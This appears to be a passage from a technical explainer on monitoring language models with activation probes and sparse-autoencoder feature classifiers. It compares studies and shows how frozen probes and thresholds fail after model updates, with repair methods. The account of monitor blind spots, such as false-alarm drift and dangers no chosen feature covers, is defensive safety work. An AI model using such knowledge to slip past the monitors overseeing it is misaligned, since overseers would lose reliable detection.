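In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features could compete with probes on raw activations at detecting requests about biological weapons. A much broader 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found less support for them. It covered 113 classification tasks and included conditions in which the features ought to help, such as scarce data, rare positive cases and wrong labels. The features won on some tasks but gave no consistent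 advantage over strong conventional methods. When the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each task, adding the feature classifiers to the candidates did not reliably improve results.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that classifiers on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features beat probes on raw activations, and they recommend these classifiers when little computing power is available for monitoring. When more is available, they prefer to add a description of the monitoring task to the conversation and then apply an ordinary probe.

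Tillman and Mossing use a logistic regression on one layer's activations as their baseline, while Kantamneni and colleagues test whether features add anything for someone who already picks the best of several conventional methods for the task. A method can beat the logistic regression and still be unnecessary, because another conventional method may do as well.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features contain no information that the activations lack, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that they lose some. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier on raw activations would therefore do at least as well as the best one on SAE features. Features can help only by making the right rule easier to find, either because few examples are available or because a linear probe cannot represent the cut-off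 at zero in the formula. How much they help will depend on the task and on whether the SAE learned a relevant feature. Bajwa and Poesio report that in the deception study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, logistic regression on raw activations was better than SAE features at telling deceptive answers from unrelated chat, and about as good at telling them from honest answers.

Qwen-Scope (2026) uses a rule that is even easier to interpret: it flags a text if any of a few chosen features is active. As with the airbag ensemble, reviewers can check each part separately. The rule's false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the features' individual rates, so five features that are each active on 0.2% of harmless texts would flag at most 1% of them. The rule will miss any danger that none of the chosen features represents, and unlike a weighted sum, it can't combine several weak signs.

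The Japanese retailer Rakuten has deployed classifiers on SAE features to find personal information in messages. This shows that the method is practical, but establishing that the features improve accuracy would require a fair comparison with a classifier on raw activations.

### When an update changes the scores

A hospital can keep using a ward chart after it buys new monitors, provided they measure the same things. But a probe reads the activations of one particular language model, so it may stop working when the company updates that model, as companies often do.

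Duan froze probes on two models and applied 12 common kinds of update to the models. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, only 1.9% of the probes lost five or more points of AUROC. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, 43% to 54% lost that much, and about one in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large losses in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes for whether a model would refuse a request.

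Probes that detect high-stakes conversations typically lost only 1.4 points of AUROC, but the share of these conversations they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 points.

Duan also found that the information usually survived the update. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair, which needs no labels, is to run the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, fit a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and keep using the old probe. In a test on 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it.

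Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined a problem that AUROC cannot show. They set the probe's threshold for 1% false alarms, froze both the probe and the threshold, and tested them on 18 combinations of a public model update and a data set. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

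The worst case was a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had trained to follow instructions, where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean going from about 10,000 false alarms a day to 151,000. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores went up for both harmful and harmless prompts. With a later Mistral update, scores went down and detection fell from 74% to 37%.

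An update can raise the false positive rate without changing AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 of these standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because harmful prompts still rank the same relative to harmless ones. In the real updates, the spread of the scores changed as well as the mean.

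Engineers can repair the threshold by running the harmless prompts they originally used to set it through the updated model, then setting it again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold does not restore lost accuracy. In the worst case, detection fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset.

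Converting the activations does not remove the need to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim converted them with one common method, AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Engineers who use Duan's repair should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

### Upkeep for one probe and for many

Averaging probes trained on subsamples would probably give little protection against updates to the language model. All the members take the same activations as input, and the shift in the average score is the average of the members' shifts. The average could even be more sensitive than a single member, because its scores on harmless prompts are usually less spread out and a shift of the same size can push more of them past the threshold.

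An ensemble with one combined score and one threshold is no harder to maintain than a single probe. Sixteen specialised probes with separate thresholds need 16 checks after every update. Duan's results suggest checking the more fragile ones first, such as those for personal information. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage. Its predictions can help engineers decide what to check first, but they don't replace the checks.

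Model updates affect probes on some layers more than others. In the comparisons that began with an untuned base model, Shire and Kim found that false alarms at the worst layer rose by a factor of 3 to 54, often far more than at the layer they had selected for the probe. An average over layers may therefore include a probe whose scores have shifted badly, but disagreement between layers on stored harmless prompts could warn of this. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) joins the activations of six layers before expressing them relative to a fixed set of reference examples. Shire and Kim report that this kind of probe lost less AUROC after updates.

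When the monitored model changes, both a classifier on SAE features and the SAE itself can become outdated, because both were trained on the old model. Duan notes that compressing a model can damage its features even when its ability to predict text hardly changes. A feature labelled "concealment" might then respond to different texts without any visible change to the classifier. Engineers can reset the threshold as easily as for any other classifier, but a reviewer has to check the labels again before relying on them. If the engineers train a new SAE, the reviewer has to start over with a new list of features.
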